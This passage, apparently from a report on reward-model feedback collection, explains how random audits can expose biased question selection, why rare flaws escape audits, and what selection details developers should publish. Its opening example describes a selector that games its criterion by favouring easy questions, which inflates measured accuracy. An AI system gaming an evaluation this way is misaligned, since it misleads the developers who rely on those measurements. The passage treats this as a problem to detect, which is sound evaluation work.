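An audit on random questions can reveal that a selector is gaming its criterion. In the earlier example of a selector that favoured easy questions, the reward model's measured accuracy rose to 91.5% although the model had not improved. On 500 random questions, the model would still score about 77.5%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 14-point gap would be obvious. A selector that inflated accuracy by only 2 points could easily go undetected in an audit of this size.

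Audits are much less useful for rare problems. If a type of case makes up a share p of the pool, the chance that n random questions include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for an audit of 500 questions, and the number of questions needed for a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

| Share of cases | Chance that 500 questions miss the type | Questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
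|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 61% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 95% | about 30,000 |

A developer with 10,000 answers can audit 500 questions, perhaps even 3,000, but not 30,000. One example of a type of question is not enough to measure the reward model's error rate on that type. A type that makes up 2% of the pool will appear about ten times in 500 questions, and if the reward model gets 30% of such cases wrong, the audit will find about three mistakes.

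The annotator also has to recognise the problem. If annotators notice a type of flaw only half the time, one that occurs in 0.1% of cases is as hard to find as one that occurs in 0.05% and is always noticed. The chance of missing it in 500 questions rises from 61% to 78%. An audit of any size will miss flaws that annotators never notice.

For rare types that the developer already knows about, searching the pool for likely examples and checking those separately is more efficient than a random audit. The results can then be combined with the rest using weights. A selector can also help if it scores the rare cases highly. Random audits are most useful for fairly common problems that the developer hasn't anticipated and the selector doesn't score highly.

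An audit measures the reward model's accuracy, but not whether random selection would have produced a better model. To find out, a developer would have to split the feedback budget, train one model on answers to selected questions and another on answers to random ones, and test both on the same audit questions. The developer can still use both sets of answers to train the final model.

### What developers would need to disclose

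People outside a company can repeat these checks only if they know how it chose its questions. Liu and colleagues note that collecting human feedback often involves adaptive querying, in which earlier answers affect later questions, so outsiders can't assume that the company chose its questions at random.

A useful technical report would describe the pool of candidate questions, the selection rule and any changes to that rule between rounds. It would give the number of questions the developer chose at random and show their results separately. It would also state whether people or a judge model answered, and how many questions the annotators skipped.

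The most useful addition to a published dataset would be each question's probability of being selected, recorded at the time of selection. This may be impossible to reconstruct later because it depends on the reward model as it was in that round. Recording it adds only one number per answer, and would let other researchers use the data to estimate error rates as well as to train models. Without it, someone who received the 190 checked replies from the chatbot example would calculate an error rate of 16.7% and be unable to correct it to 4.8%.
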